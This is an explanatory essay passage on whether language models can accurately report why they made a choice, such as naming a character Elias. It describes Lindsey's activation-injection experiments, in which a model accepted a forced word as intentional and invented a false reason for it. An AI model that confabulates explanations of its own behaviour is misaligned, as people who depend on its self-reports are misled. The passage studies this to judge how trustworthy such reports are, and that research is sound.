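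In another experiment that comes close to this question, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, it accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it.

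The model's answer depended on activity from before the word appeared, since adding the pattern afterwards did not have the same effect. So a model may have some access to whether a name was already likely when it wrote the name. But the model's explanation for the word was false, because a researcher had added the pattern. A model could therefore be right that it "meant" to write Elias and still invent the reason.

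The model also has no access to some of the causes of its choice. The random draw takes place outside the network, so the model cannot report that the number was 0.58, and its activations contain no list of the training examples that shaped its parameters. Its answer that Elias sounds old and weathered and suits a keeper may be a sensible comment on the name, but it doesn't show whether the choice came from a direct preference for the name, the coastal setting or avoidance.

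A model's accurate answer about why it chose a name may not come from introspection. A model trained on news articles about the lighthouse keeper could correctly write that Elias is a common default name in chatbot stories. Lindsey calls such a report ungrounded because it would stay the same even if different activity inside the model had produced the name.

One could test a model's reasons by changing the name Elias to Tobias in a finished story and asking the model why it chose that name. If it explains Tobias just as confidently, its explanation of Elias is poor evidence of what caused the choice. A more demanding test would suppress the activity inside the model that makes Elias likely, have the model write a new story, and check whether its explanation changes as its first account predicts.

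Models may do better when asked about a general habit. Lindsey cites experiments in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. In other experiments, models trained to weigh the features of a decision in a particular way could report the weights fairly accurately, and training improved their reports. A model might therefore answer "Which names do you use most often?" more reliably than "Why that one?" Anyone could check the answer by collecting a thousand stories, though it would not explain how the model came to favour those names.

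### When prediction and correction are enough

Many purposes don't require knowing how a network produces its stories. A publisher who wants to know how often a chatbot will name a character Elias needs only the rate. McCoy and colleagues predicted which ciphers GPT-4 would perform poorly on without examining its activations. A developer can remove a habit without mapping the circuit behind it, as OpenAI set out to do with the creature words. If the stories are then varied and readers like them, the developer has solved the practical problem, and a complete map of the network might add nothing useful.

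This view is reasonable as long as the remedy is tested on everything that matters, because a correction can move the habit elsewhere. When favourite names were banned, for example, new favourites replaced them. Where the habit moves depends on which of the three processes is responsible. If training favours the name directly, banning lighthouses would leave Elias in some other job. If the name comes with the coastal setting, banning Elias would leave a lighthouse keeper with another name. If the cause is avoidance, banning lighthouses would move the stories to the next most common harmless setting, perhaps a clockmaker's shop.

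A developer can find some of a model's habits without knowing their cause by counting repeated names, but a count covers only what someone has thought to measure. A model could pass a test of names and settings while nearly all its stories still end with the hero quietly accepting a loss. Knowing which process produced the repeated names would help the developer decide what else to check.
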